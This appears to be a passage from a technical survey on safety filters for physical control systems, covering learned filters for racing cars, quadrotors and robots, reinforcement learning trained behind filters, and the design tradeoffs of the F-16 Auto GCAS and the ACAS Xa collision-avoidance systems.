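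How much a safety filter slows a car depends on what the filter is designed to certify. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares filters in races between simulated one-tenth-scale cars, with 1,000 races for each filter. The first filter checks only whether the car can avoid an accident. It kept 98.2 per cent of races safe, but the car often remained stuck behind a slower opponent, and two laps took 111 seconds on average. The second checks whether the car can safely get ahead and stay ahead. It kept 98.0 per cent of races safe, and two laps took 97 seconds, nearly 13 per cent less. A third filter, designed to get the car ahead but not to keep it there, was the worst on both measures, with 57 per cent of races safe and an average of 116 seconds. The second filter was almost as safe as the first, so the first filter's extra 14 seconds came from its narrow goal.

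*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly how much lap time a wider uncertainty set adds. It solves the quadrotor team's game for a full-size car. The game has eight state variables, too many for a grid, so a neural network approximates V, the smallest distance from danger. The network's inputs include the shape of the track ahead and the friction coefficient, which measures how much force the tyres can produce for a given load, so the filter can adapt to a new track or surface without retraining.

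In simulations on 11 tracks not used to train the network, the car averaged 13.07 metres per second when the filter used the correct friction value, 0.92. When the filter allowed for friction up to 10 per cent higher or lower, the average fell to 12.66, about 3 per cent slower. The car stayed on the track in both cases. At other friction levels, the wider range reduced speed by 0.5 to 8 per cent, with the largest reduction at 0.6. On the training tracks, the reduction at 0.92 was less than 1 per cent, so the slowdown depends on the track as well as the friction.

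These figures may understate the lap time that a real guarantee would add. To cover a range of friction, the filter takes the lowest V that the network gives for any value in the range. A positive result means some safe strategy exists for each friction value, but these strategies may differ. When the friction is unknown, the car needs a single strategy that works for every value in the range. The two-stage plan for power plants failed for the same reason.

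The simulations also show the danger of assuming a low friction value instead of a wide range. An error of 0.1 in the assumed value did no harm. When the value was 0.2 too high, the car left the track in 43 per cent of runs, because the filter overestimated what the car could recover from. When it was 0.2 too low, the car still left the track in 40 per cent of runs. An uncertainty set that contains only slippery roads excludes roads with good grip, and according to Sahin and colleagues, commands chosen for a slippery road can take a car with more grip off the track.

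The researchers then tested the filter on a real electric car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the track. The filter changed the driver's commands 84 per cent of the time and kept the car inside the boundaries in every session. But it constrains only the car's centre of gravity, so it would allow the wheels to cross the line. Measured accelerations differed from the model's by up to 3.2 m/s², about a third of gravitational acceleration. The filter worked despite that error, but Sahin and colleagues call their certificate "uncertified" because the network only approximates the solution of the game.

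With an autonomous racing controller, average lap times on an oval ranged from 17.85 to 18.43 seconds, depending on how the researchers had trained the filter's network. This spread of about 3 per cent is between filters, so it does not measure how much a filter slows the car. The researchers had deliberately tuned the controller to drive too fast, and without a filter it left the track in every simulated run. The real-car tests included no unfiltered laps.

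All sessions took place on dry tarmac, with no rain in the previous 24 hours. The researchers also tried assumed friction values between 0.80 and 1.00, and the car stayed within the boundaries each time. They did not test 0.72 or 1.12, the values at which the simulated car had begun to leave the track. A shower could change the friction by more than that during a lap, and the filter would then need a new estimate before the next corner.

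## Reinforcement learning behind a safety filter

Oh and colleagues proved in October 2025 that a policy trained behind a perfect safety filter can match the best policy that is always safe, provided it later runs behind the same filter.

### The filtered process

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the policy observes the state s, chooses an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. The return is the sum of all rewards, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

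The filtered process is the same, except that when the policy proposes action a in state s, the machine carries out φ(s, a), where φ is the filter. The policy then receives the resulting reward and next state. It needs no information about the filter because it learns the filter's effects from experience, as it learns the effects of friction or weight.

Let Ω* be the maximal safe set. An action is safe if it is certain to leave the system in Ω*. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.

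1. Training starts in Ω*, and every action that reaches the machine keeps it there. Training is therefore safe, however bad the policy's proposals are.
2. The best return V(s) that an always-safe policy can achieve satisfies the Bellman equation, V(s) = max over safe a of [r(s, a) + γ × the average of V at the next state].
3. In the filtered process the policy may propose anything, but the actions that reach the machine are exactly the safe ones, because the filter passes all of them and produces no others. The best return in the filtered process therefore satisfies the same equation.
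4. Since γ is less than 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the two best returns are equal.
5. A policy within ε of the best return in the filtered process takes the same actions and earns the same rewards when it runs behind the filter on the real machine. It is therefore within ε of the best safe policy.

The proof holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes. Even a filter that braked hard at every intervention would leave the best return unchanged, because a fully trained policy can propose the best safe action itself.

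But "fully trained" is a strong condition. The filtered process is an ordinary decision process, so an algorithm that provably converges on such processes also converges on this one, as long as it still explores enough. An algorithm that tends to settle on a mediocre policy without a filter may do the same with one. The theorem also assumes that the machine's behaviour does not change over time, so it does not apply if rain starts halfway through a race.

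### Where model error costs performance

Whether an action is safe depends on every next state that has any chance of occurring. To build a perfect filter, an engineer would therefore need to know exactly which outcomes are possible, which requires an uncertainty set that is honest and no wider than necessary.

If the boiler's engineer assumes a disturbance bound of 0.3 instead of the true 0.1, steps 2 and 3 of the proof still hold, but the set of permitted actions is smaller. The learner reaches the best return this filter allows, but the model error has lowered the set-point from 0.9 to 0.7, and further training cannot recover the lost performance.

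Assuming 0.05 causes the opposite problem, because a learner rewarded for output will find the unsafe set-point of 0.95. A good learner tends to exploit any place where the filter is too permissive and the reward is higher.

Oh and colleagues recommend training with the most permissive safety filter available. But an engineer who does not know the true bound cannot tell whether a more permissive filter is closer to perfect or already unsafe. A later paper from the same group, *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that the most permissive design can be fragile. In its simulations of a four-legged robot, another learned policy chose disturbances to make the robot fail. Without a filter, the robot stayed safe in 16 per cent of 50 trials. With a filter that does nothing until the last safe moment, it stayed safe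 in 38 per cent and often made little progress. A barrier filter, which intervenes earlier, kept it safe in every trial and changed its commands less.

The last-moment filter is perfect in theory, but both filters used learned approximations, and a filter that intervenes only at the last moment has no margin for error in estimating when that moment is. A little more caution improved both performance and safety, as it did on the Caltech tower.

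### A simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with a small car that steers by driving its two wheels at different speeds. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns more reward for driving faster round a circle and keeping closer to the line, and it must not cross a wall.

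The car's observations contain 40 numbers in one task and 72 in the other, far too many to compute Ω* on a grid. The researchers therefore trained a fallback policy to avoid failure and a value function to estimate how safe each state is. They built two filters from the policy and the value function.

- The value filter overrides an action if the value function rates it below a threshold.
- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It passes the action only if the car comes almost to a stop without an accident.

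They trained the driving policy behind each filter with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning algorithm. For comparison, they also trained policies using SAC without a filter and using constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the average amount of violation instead of forbidding it. They ran each method five times with different random seeds.

The rollout filter had no violations in any run. The value filter had some, because its value function is only approximate, but fewer than either baseline. In the Goal task, both filtered policies matched the return of unfiltered SAC, while CPO needed much longer training to reach it. In the Circle task, the policy trained behind the rollout filter learned fastest and got the highest return.

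A filter cannot raise the best achievable return, since it only removes options, so the result in the Circle task must mean that unfiltered SAC had not found the best policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter made the search easier by cutting out unsafe attempts, which are frequent in a task that rewards speed near a wall. Unsafe driving also lost unfiltered SAC any further reward, because its episodes ended at the first violation. The experiment therefore compares several ways of learning to drive safely, and does not show how much reward a car could earn by ignoring the walls.

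The count of zero violations covers only the training of the driving policy. Training the fallback policy took another 2 million simulated steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the driving tasks, and a policy can hardly learn which situations lead to failure without failing during training. Engineers can reuse the fallback policy for other tasks with the same car and obstacles. But they would normally have to train it in a simulator, which introduces model error, because few could afford the crashes.

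These tests contained no such error. The researchers trained and tested the filters in the same simulator and report no test in which the car's behaviour changed between training and testing. The rollout filter's predictions were as good as they could be, so it needed little margin, and its clearance from obstacles was 2 centimetres. Suppose a real car travels at 1 metre per second and the filter expects it to brake at 2 m/s², which would stop it in 25 centimetres. If the brakes are 10 per cent weaker than expected, the car travels nearly 3 centimetres further and hits the obstacle.

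### Comparing a learned filter with the exact answer

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem simple enough to have a known solution. An object moves along a line with an acceleration of at most 1 in either direction and must stay within 1 unit of the centre. The reward favours the points 2 units either side of the centre, which are outside the safe range. The best safe controller heads for the edge of the safe range and brakes at full strength just in time to stop there.

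FAITH learns both its filter and its policy. One neural network estimates the worst harm that will follow from an action even if the machine acts as safely as possible afterwards. A second network, the filter, makes the smallest change to the proposed action that brings this estimate down to a safe level. The task policy then trains behind the filter with the PPO algorithm, using only the task's reward.

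Returns in the table are negative, so a number closer to zero is better. The safety figures cover starting states from which the object could avoid a violation.

| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best safe controller | −219.37 | 100% |
| PPO behind an exact barrier filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| FAITH, policy not trained through the filter | −230.45 | 97.5% |
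| PPO behind a crude filter, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| PPO behind a crude filter, permissive setting | −187.46 | 0% |

The first two rows support the theorem, because a policy trained behind an exact filter lost only 0.03. With FAITH's learned filter, the loss grew by a further 1.24.

The crude filter is a rare measured example of a policy trained behind a filter whose model is wrong. Its model ignores the limit on acceleration and assumes that the object can change speed instantly. At the cautious setting, this error reduced return by 22 units, about 17 times FAITH's loss, and the filter still did not prevent every violation. At the permissive setting, every run had violations. Those runs also earned 32 units more than the best safe controller, so the best safe policy in this task earns far less than the best policy.

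Zhang and colleagues then simulated a humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk as commanded while keeping its whole body out of protected areas. Without a filter, the walking policy entered a protected area in about 20 per cent of 4,096 trials. FAITH did so in only two trials (0.05 per cent) and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. Because the unfiltered policy was free to be unsafe, this comparison can include the harm from failures. FAITH is the better choice if entering a protected area is worse than losing about 13 per cent of one trial's reward, as it clearly would be if the area contained a person.

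A simpler filter did almost as well in this task. It treats the robot as a single moving body and adjusts only its commanded walking speed. At one setting, its return was practically the same as FAITH's, but it had 12 unsafe trials and FAITH had two.

When the simulated robot was pushed at the start of each trial, keeping it safe reduced its return much more. FAITH kept 85.5 per cent of trials safe, compared with 21.5 per cent without a filter, but its return fell by 35 per cent because the robot often let itself fall away from the protected area. The simpler filter kept 84.5 per cent of trials safe and lost only 6 per cent of the return. The difference in safety between the two filters is small enough to be due to chance.

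In some of these trials no action was safe. FAITH's filter then searches for the least harmful action instead of returning no solution. In training, the filter minimises the squared change to the proposed action plus λ times the predicted harm above the safe level. If actions range from −1 to 1, the squared change is at most 4, so a filter that minimises this sum exactly chooses an action whose predicted harm is at most 4/λ above the lowest possible value. With a large λ, the filter's action is therefore nearly the least harmful one, if the predictions are right.

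Safety can also drop abruptly when the maximum λ is lowered. In the object-on-a-line problem, 99.99 per cent of runs remained safe when the maximum was halved, but only 0.01 per cent did when it was cut to a quarter of its original value. Zhang and colleagues state that FAITH has no formal guarantee of safety, because its networks contain learning errors and λ is finite.

### Adding the filter after training

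Suppose a delivery robot can reach its destination in 10 seconds through a narrow passage or in 14 seconds by going round. A safety filter slows the robot in the passage, so that route takes 20 seconds. A policy trained without the filter still chooses the passage and arrives after 20 seconds, while one trained behind the filter goes round and arrives after 14. The filter therefore adds 4 seconds if the policy trains behind it and 10 if it is added after training. If the engineer then widens the uncertainty set until the filter cannot certify any speed in the passage as safe, the first robot waits at the entrance forever, while the second still arrives after 14 seconds.

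In FAITH's tests, the version whose policy did not train through the filter earned less than half the return in the Circle task (9.0 instead of 19.2). It was also slightly less safe.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) studied the effect in more detail in *Safety Filtering While Training*, using a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a figure of eight. The path extended about 5 per cent beyond the permitted area, so perfect tracking was unsafe. They trained some policies without a filter, with various penalties for breaking the limits, and others behind a predictive filter, with a penalty for each correction it made. The highest possible return was 250.

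| Training | Return with no filter | Return with filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 222.1 | 200.2 |
| No filter, penalty 0.01 | 229.0 | 208.3 |
| No filter, penalty 0.1 | 222.2 | 210.3 |
| Behind filter, correction penalty 1 | 31.2 | 214.1 |
| Behind filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |

Adding the filter to the policy trained without a penalty reduced its return by 10 per cent. One reason is chattering, in which the policy keeps trying to cross a limit and the filter keeps stopping it, so the vehicle jerks back and forth. The best policy trained behind the filter did 7 per cent better than this one, but only about 2 per cent better than the best policy trained with an ordinary penalty, and returns varied by about 14 between runs. A well-chosen penalty therefore provided most of the benefit of training behind the filter. But it did not make training safe, as policies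 trained without the filter broke the limits on at least two-thirds of training steps, compared with about 0.2 per cent for those trained behind it.

A policy can also come to depend on the filter. The return of the policy that scored highest with the filter fell from 214.1 to 31.2 without it. Raising the correction penalty to 10 removed this dependence in the average return and reduced the filtered return by less than 2 per cent, although the quadrotor still broke its limits without the filter. *CBF-RL* (2025) similarly reports that a policy trained only behind a barrier filter became markedly worse without it, while one that also received a safety reward could still reach its goal.

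A late filter is an even greater disadvantage in competition. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the separation theorem to two-player games. If both players use perfect filters and neither can do better by changing its policy, neither could do better with any other safe policy in the original game. They tested the idea with simulated four-legged robots, one trying to reach a line and the other defending it. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

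The policies that trained behind a filter won 77.5 per cent of these games. When the researchers added the same filter to four kinds of policy that had trained without one, three of the four won less often, by about 10 to 22 percentage points. In a symmetric version of the game, in which both robots attacked, adding the filter after training made all four kinds safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. Even the policies trained behind the filter broke a safety rule in 10 to 12 per cent of games, and Wu and colleagues leave the theory of such imperfect filters as an open question.

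The problem also affects robots that learn from human demonstrations to turn images and instructions into movements. A filter can push these robots into situations that no demonstration covered. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes collecting more varied demonstrations, so that the robots have some experience of such situations.

### A learned filter that can be certified

None of these learned filters comes with a certificate. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a filter that an engineer can check after training. Like a predictive filter, it solves a small optimization problem to find, among the actions that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, the one closest to the proposed action. Reinforcement learning chooses the numbers in these inequalities, which an engineer would ordinarily derive from a model.

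The certificate applies to a linear system, x' = Ax + Bu, and a safe region bounded by flat sides. The check searches for the state in the region and the proposed action for which the filtered action takes the system furthest beyond one of the sides. If even this worst case stays inside, the filter keeps the system in the region forever. The search is generally too hard to solve exactly, so Yin and colleagues suggest an easier problem that gives an upper limit on the worst excess. If the limit is zero or less, the certificate holds. Otherwise, the filter may be unsafe or the limit may be too loose.

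Training needs no model, but the certification check requires the matrices A and B and assumes they contain no error. If a disturbance could move the next state up to 0.1 closer to a side of the region, the filter would pass only if its worst case stayed at least 0.1 inside, and a filter that used the region right up to its edge would fail. Yin and colleagues leave system uncertainty to future work, so the certificate does not yet address the tradeoff between honest guarantees and performance. It also assumes that the filter solves its optimization problem exactly, although they found about ten steps of an approximate method good enough in practice.

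In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the learned filter had no violations at any tested level of noise in the controller's commands. In one tracking test, the cart broke its limits on 68 per cent of steps with a conventional predictive filter, compared with 23 per cent without a filter. The conventional filter used a linear approximation of the nonlinear cart, whereas the learned filter was trained on the simulated cart itself and had no such mismatch. However, the learned filter's certificate does not cover the cart, because the cart is nonlinear.

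The conventional filter may also have been a weak baseline. In another test, it ran out of permitted actions on a linear system, even though an exact model was available. With an exact model and a suitable final region for its plans, a predictive filter that starts with a safe plan should always have a safe plan, whatever the controller proposes.

### Filters on real machines

Moving from simulation to hardware changes the dynamics, but few of these studies measured by how much. FAITH's trials on a real humanoid were demonstrations without safety statistics. Wu and colleagues tested their robots in the game against a person, with ten trials in each role. The filtered robot succeeded in seven trials in each role, and stayed safe in eight as attacker and nine as defender. The best unfiltered robot succeeded in five as attacker and six as defender. All the robots had trained with randomly varied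 dynamics, so the trials do not show how much of the model error the filter itself could tolerate.

*SAFE-GIL* (2024) describes a clearer case of model error. Researchers added a filter to a quadrotor that had learned to fly by imitation. The filter's model left out the delay between a command and its effect, and the real quadrotor still had collisions. In simulation without the delay, the same interventions kept the vehicle safe. The late interventions also disrupted the task, because the policy could not return to its route afterward. The quadrotor swung from one side of the space to the other until the filter intervened again.

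Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the model error on their real quadrotor. The largest error was 0.1267, but they built the filter for an error of 0.0515, the mean plus three standard deviations, because the data contained many outliers. The uncertainty set was therefore not honest, since it excluded some of the errors they had measured. They also let the filter exceed its limits at a penalty, so that it always had a solution.

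Over five flights each, the best policy trained behind the filter scored 316 out of a possible 375. A policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty scored 264 when the researchers added the filter, and one trained with a penalty scored 312. The 20 per cent advantage over the policy trained with neither was much larger than in simulation, and the researchers suspect this was because the filter was more cautious on the real vehicle. If so, training behind the filter matters more when the uncertainty set is wider. But the task, the model and the control rate also differed between the two experiments, so the cause is uncertain.

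Other hardware experiments come close to varying the error bound. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) compares filters on a robot arm that must not cross a line. The arm crossed it when the filter ignored disturbances or used an estimate of them with no allowance for error. An allowance that adapted during the motion gave a narrower bound than a fixed one. The comparison covers safety and the width of the bound, but it involves no learned policy whose return could fall. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) measures return in simulation, where a stricter threshold made a car safer but reduced its reward. Its hardware test shows only that the filter can keep a soft robotic limb inside a chosen region.

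No published hardware study appears to vary the assumed error bound and report both the return and how often the filter intervened. The quadrotor experiment already has most of what such a study would need. Researchers could fly the same figure of eight with bounds of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.13. For each bound, they could train one policy behind the filter and also add the filter to a finished policy. A bound of 0.13 would cover every recorded error, but the filter might no longer find a permitted action.

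## Aircraft collision avoidance: safeguards that must not be a nuisance

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a safety filter that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns it afterwards. Its designers ranked avoiding needless interventions above preventing crashes. The uncertified controller in this case is the pilot, who can black out in a tight turn, lose their sense of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin developed the system with NASA and the US Air Force. According to Air Force statistics cited in the company's *Auto GCAS*, crashes in which a pilot flew an undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

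### Predicting the escape

Mark Skoog managed the project at NASA. Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, describes a calculation that the aircraft's computer repeats throughout the flight.

1. It reads ground heights from a digital map, within a fan or circle around the expected path. It keeps only the highest point in each band of distance, which gives a side view of the terrain.
2. It predicts what would happen if a recovery began now. The aircraft carries on as it is for a short delay, rolls its wings level, pulls up at 5 g and climbs away in a straight line.
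3. It compares this path with the side view, allowing for errors in both.
4. If the two touch, the autopilot flies the recovery at once.

Because of the third step, a pilot can dive straight at a mountain and the system will not intervene as long as the predicted escape still clears it. The backup barrier functions described earlier use the same idea.

Keeping only the highest point in each band is cautious, because a peak off to one side counts as if it were straight ahead. A wider scan covers more of the directions the aircraft might go, but is also more likely to trigger a recovery when a pilot flies along a valley.

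### How a buffer interferes with low flying

The map, the navigation and the autopilot all have errors, so the buffer between the predicted path and the ground has to be large enough to cover them. One aim of Skoog's flight tests was to measure how much each contributed to the total error.

Suppose an F-16 dives at 10 degrees and 250 metres per second to fire at a target, losing 43 metres of height each second. If the pull-up begins half a second after the decision to recover, the aircraft drops 22 metres in the meantime. A 5 g pull-up then curves its path upwards with a radius of about 1,600 metres, which takes another 24 metres of height. With no errors, the system could wait until the aircraft was 46 metres above the ground to start the recovery.

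Suppose the map may be wrong by up to 20 metres and the navigation by up to 12, and a slow or weak response may use up to 14 metres more height than predicted. A buffer that covers the worst case is the sum of these, 46 metres. The predicted recovery itself uses another 46, so the system must start it at 92 metres. A pilot who intends to pull up at 85 metres is in no danger, but the system interrupts every attack.

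If the three errors are independent, an engineer might instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 27 metres. The recovery then starts at 73 metres and the pilot can attack undisturbed. But like the 43 MW reserve for 200 wind farms, this buffer is too small if the errors are all at their worst at once. The aircraft would then need 19 metres more height than it has.

The pilot's habits therefore limit the buffer to at most 39 metres, but the worst-case errors require at least 46, so no buffer satisfies both. A map accurate to 10 metres would reduce the required minimum to 36 metres, and a buffer could then cover the worst-case errors and still be tolerable to the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of safety filters, lists among the requirements for Auto GCAS that terrain data be detailed and accurate enough for operation that is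 both safe and "nuisance free".

The pilot also has some control over the system. According to FlightGlobal, in an early version that the US and Swedish air forces tested, the pilot chose a minimum height above the terrain for each mission. The 2021 list still requires a choice of protection levels.

### Why preventing collisions comes third

Skoog's slides give the design criteria "in order of priority".

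1. Do no harm. The system may take over only with "reasonable certainty that it will not make the situation worse".
2. Do not impede the pilot's mission, which requires flight without nuisances.
3. Prevent collisions.

An ordinary safety filter puts the third item first. The 2021 survey describes the practical consequences of the order used here. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow, its nose is too high relative to the airflow, or a subsystem the system relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

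Nuisances ranked so high because of experience with earlier warning systems. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the technology's main limitation. Pilots soon ignored the warnings or switched the systems off, and flying into the ground remained the leading cause of aircraft loss in the US Air Force. According to documentation from the FAA VAIL Project, repeated unwanted recoveries could also distract or disorient a pilot, creating a new danger.

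Engineers have to define a nuisance to enforce such a requirement. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses the word for interventions that are unnecessary, badly timed or disruptive. It reports a consensus that a recovery is not a nuisance if it is "timely and aggressive". The two qualities are linked because a harder pull can start later. In the example above, a gentler 3 g pull would use 48 metres of height instead of 24, so the system would have to interrupt the pilot sooner.

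*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) states that the system acts only after the moment when a human pilot would have acted. The reasoning, according to Aviation Today (2018), is that a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would have reacted by then. With this test, the system does not have to infer what the pilot is trying to do, but much of the margin has gone by the time it acts.

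Skoog's team measured that margin as "available reaction time", the number of seconds by which a recovery could start late and still succeed. A buffer of 27 metres gives about 0.6 seconds in the 10-degree dive, but only 0.2 seconds in a 30-degree dive at the same speed. A limit in seconds works for both dives, whereas a fixed distance would protect the pilot less in the steeper one.

The test plan set aside separate groups of flights to look for nuisances, first in structured manoeuvres, then in unstructured flying and finally in an operational assessment. Other flights tested the recoveries, at speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum and in dives of up to 90 degrees. The crew simulated every run beforehand. They began with at least 4 seconds of available reaction time, then reduced it to 3, 2 and finally no less than 1.5 seconds.

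The developers also used a button that lets a disoriented pilot start an automatic recovery. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* describes techniques for deriving nuisance criteria from this pilot-activated recovery, presumably because the timing of the button press shows when a pilot thinks it is time to pull up.

### Tested rather than proved

The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that the test programme finished in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 0.18 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. They may not have been typical, because the 2009 plan names two mountains and the area around Edwards Air Force Base as test sites, while the fleet flies all over the world.

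The system's assurance consists of this evidence, simulation and continuous checks for faults. Nobody has published a proof that the recovery succeeds for every permitted combination of map, navigation and response error, so the system has no certificate in the sense used so far. Testing is more persuasive here than for most controllers because Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and always flies the same simple manoeuvre.

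The system also has a good service record. Lockheed Martin's website credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 F-16s and 12 pilots. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, and announced that Israel's F-16s would get it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

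A count of rescues cannot give a success rate, because it leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent. But it shows that pilots leave the system on, which they often did not do with earlier systems.

### ACAS X and the price of an alert

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. It locates the other aircraft by interrogating its transponder, then applies rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, replaces those rules with a probabilistic model of where the other aircraft may go next and a Markov decision process that selects the best response, according to FlightGlobal.

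In a decision process of this kind, a designer can assign a penalty to alerts as well as to near-collisions. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a near-collision and 0.001 for an alert. The best policy alerts only when doing so lowers the probability of a near-collision by more than 0.001. Raising the penalty for alerts makes the system alert less often but leaves more risk, and the designer can see the alert rate and risk that the model predicts before anyone flies with the system.

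EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) compares the two systems for European airspace. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, built a statistical model of close encounters from over 12 million flight hours of radar data. It then ran both systems on simulated encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. It counted a near-collision when two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

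| Measure, when pilots follow the instructions | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions, as a share of those with no system | 4.9% | 3.7 to 4.2% |
| Number of alerts | baseline | about 60% fewer |
| Very close encounters that produce an alert | 97% | 85% |

Without either system, the simulated aircraft had 3,835 near-collisions. About 190 remained with TCAS and between 140 and 160 with ACAS Xa, a reduction of 16 to 24 per cent from TCAS. The 24 per cent reduction applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its own position. ACAS Xa was both safer and less intrusive than TCAS because it used a better model of the risk to decide which alerts to leave out.

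A European research programme, SESAR, had set the standards for this comparison in advance. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 11-A1 Contextual Note* (2019) describes two tiers of indicators, covering both safety and compatibility with normal operations, each with a proposed threshold. In the top tier, ACAS Xa had to reduce both the risk of near-collision and the number of alerts by at least 5 per cent, so it would have failed if it had improved safety by alerting more often. SESAR hoped for reductions of 25 per cent.

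The designers of Auto GCAS and ACAS Xa measured and limited both risk and interference, instead of first choosing a safety margin and then seeing how much performance was left. Few of the filters in earlier sections were designed this way. EUROCONTROL, like the F-16's designers, argues that frequent false alerts may teach pilots to ignore the alerts that matter.

ACAS Xa missed one top-tier threshold. SESAR wanted instructions in at least 95 per cent of very close encounters, which in the busy airspace around airports means passing within half a nautical mile and 400 feet. ACAS Xa gave them in 85 per cent. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting it anyway. In all the encounters without instructions, the aircraft were closing on each other very slowly, and the safety simulations showed no harm from the missing alerts. EUROCONTROL also treated the thresholds as a guide, because SESAR had written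 them for developing the system, not approving it. FlightGlobal reports that European Union law now lets airliners carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS.

### Encounters that differ from the model

That comparison depends on how well the encounter model matches real traffic. EUROCONTROL built a new model because the existing European ones were more than ten years old and traffic had changed. Airliners were flying higher and often descending more slowly, and the control centre in Maastricht had gone from about 2,000 navigation points to nearly 9,000. The new model uses data from 2015 and 2016 plus one day in 2018, so it will go out of date too. It leaves out wind and future operations. Encounters between three or more aircraft are so rare that EUROCONTROL had too few recordings to model them, so it relied on American simulations.

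The policy was somewhat sensitive to poor measurements. With the largest errors that the standards allow, and other aircraft that do not broadcast their positions, ACAS Xa left 39 per cent more risk than TCAS between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. EUROCONTROL had 94 per cent confidence in that difference, just short of its 95 per cent target. Its analysts traced the problem to encounters in which both aircraft climb or descend together and ACAS Xa tells one to level off after crossing the other's altitude. This sometimes caused a near-collision that would not otherwise have occurred. None of the encounters recorded by radar ended like that, and real measurement errors are probably smaller than those assumed here.

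Pilots can also behave differently from the model. In the standard simulation, they respond to a first instruction after five seconds, with a gentle, fixed acceleration. When one of the two pilots ignored the instruction, the risk was about 47 per cent lower with ACAS Xa than with TCAS, a much larger reduction than when both obeyed.

That test exists because of accidents. After the mid-air collision at Überlingen in Germany in 2002, investigators found that when two aircraft were climbing or descending together and one did not follow its instruction, TCAS 7.0 often failed to reverse the other's instruction in time. Version 7.1 checks whether pilots comply. The older logic was written by hand, so hand-written rules can rest on a false assumption as easily as an optimized model can. They may also be harder to check, because nobody has written the assumption down as a probability.

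Neither system has a bound that covers all these departures, so EUROCONTROL recommends monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its working life. It notes that two recent software faults in TCAS equipment got through careful validation and took more than a year to find and fix.

### Accidents that a quiet safeguard may miss

A safeguard tuned to avoid nuisance alerts will sometimes stay inactive when it should have acted. For ACAS Xa, the most likely cases are very close encounters without an alert. The simulations found no added risk in these encounters, but that finding depends on the aircraft continuing to behave as modelled. Two aircraft drifting slowly together have little room left if one turns unexpectedly.

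However, fewer alerts can also prevent accidents, because an instruction to climb or descend may itself bring two aircraft too close together. EUROCONTROL counted these induced near-collisions separately and found that ACAS Xa caused fewer of them than TCAS across the whole airspace, at least when the other aircraft broadcast its position and measurements were accurate.

For Auto GCAS, the clearest gap comes from the rule about failed subsystems. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16 without the system crashed into the sea, and critics asked why the air force had not yet installed it. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a former instructor, Huang Yang-te, warned against blaming the crash on the system's absence, since Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and could not have acted if that computer had failed. This limit on protection is known, but the crash is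 not a documented case of Auto GCAS failing to prevent one, because the aircraft lacked the system. The best evidence for the objection would be a crash in which Auto GCAS did not activate because it was designed to avoid nuisances, but the published totals list only rescues.

The Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. A more cautious version might prevent the rest. But if the claim is right and pilots always leave the present system on, even a version that never missed would save fewer lives if it were off in more than 2 per cent of these emergencies.
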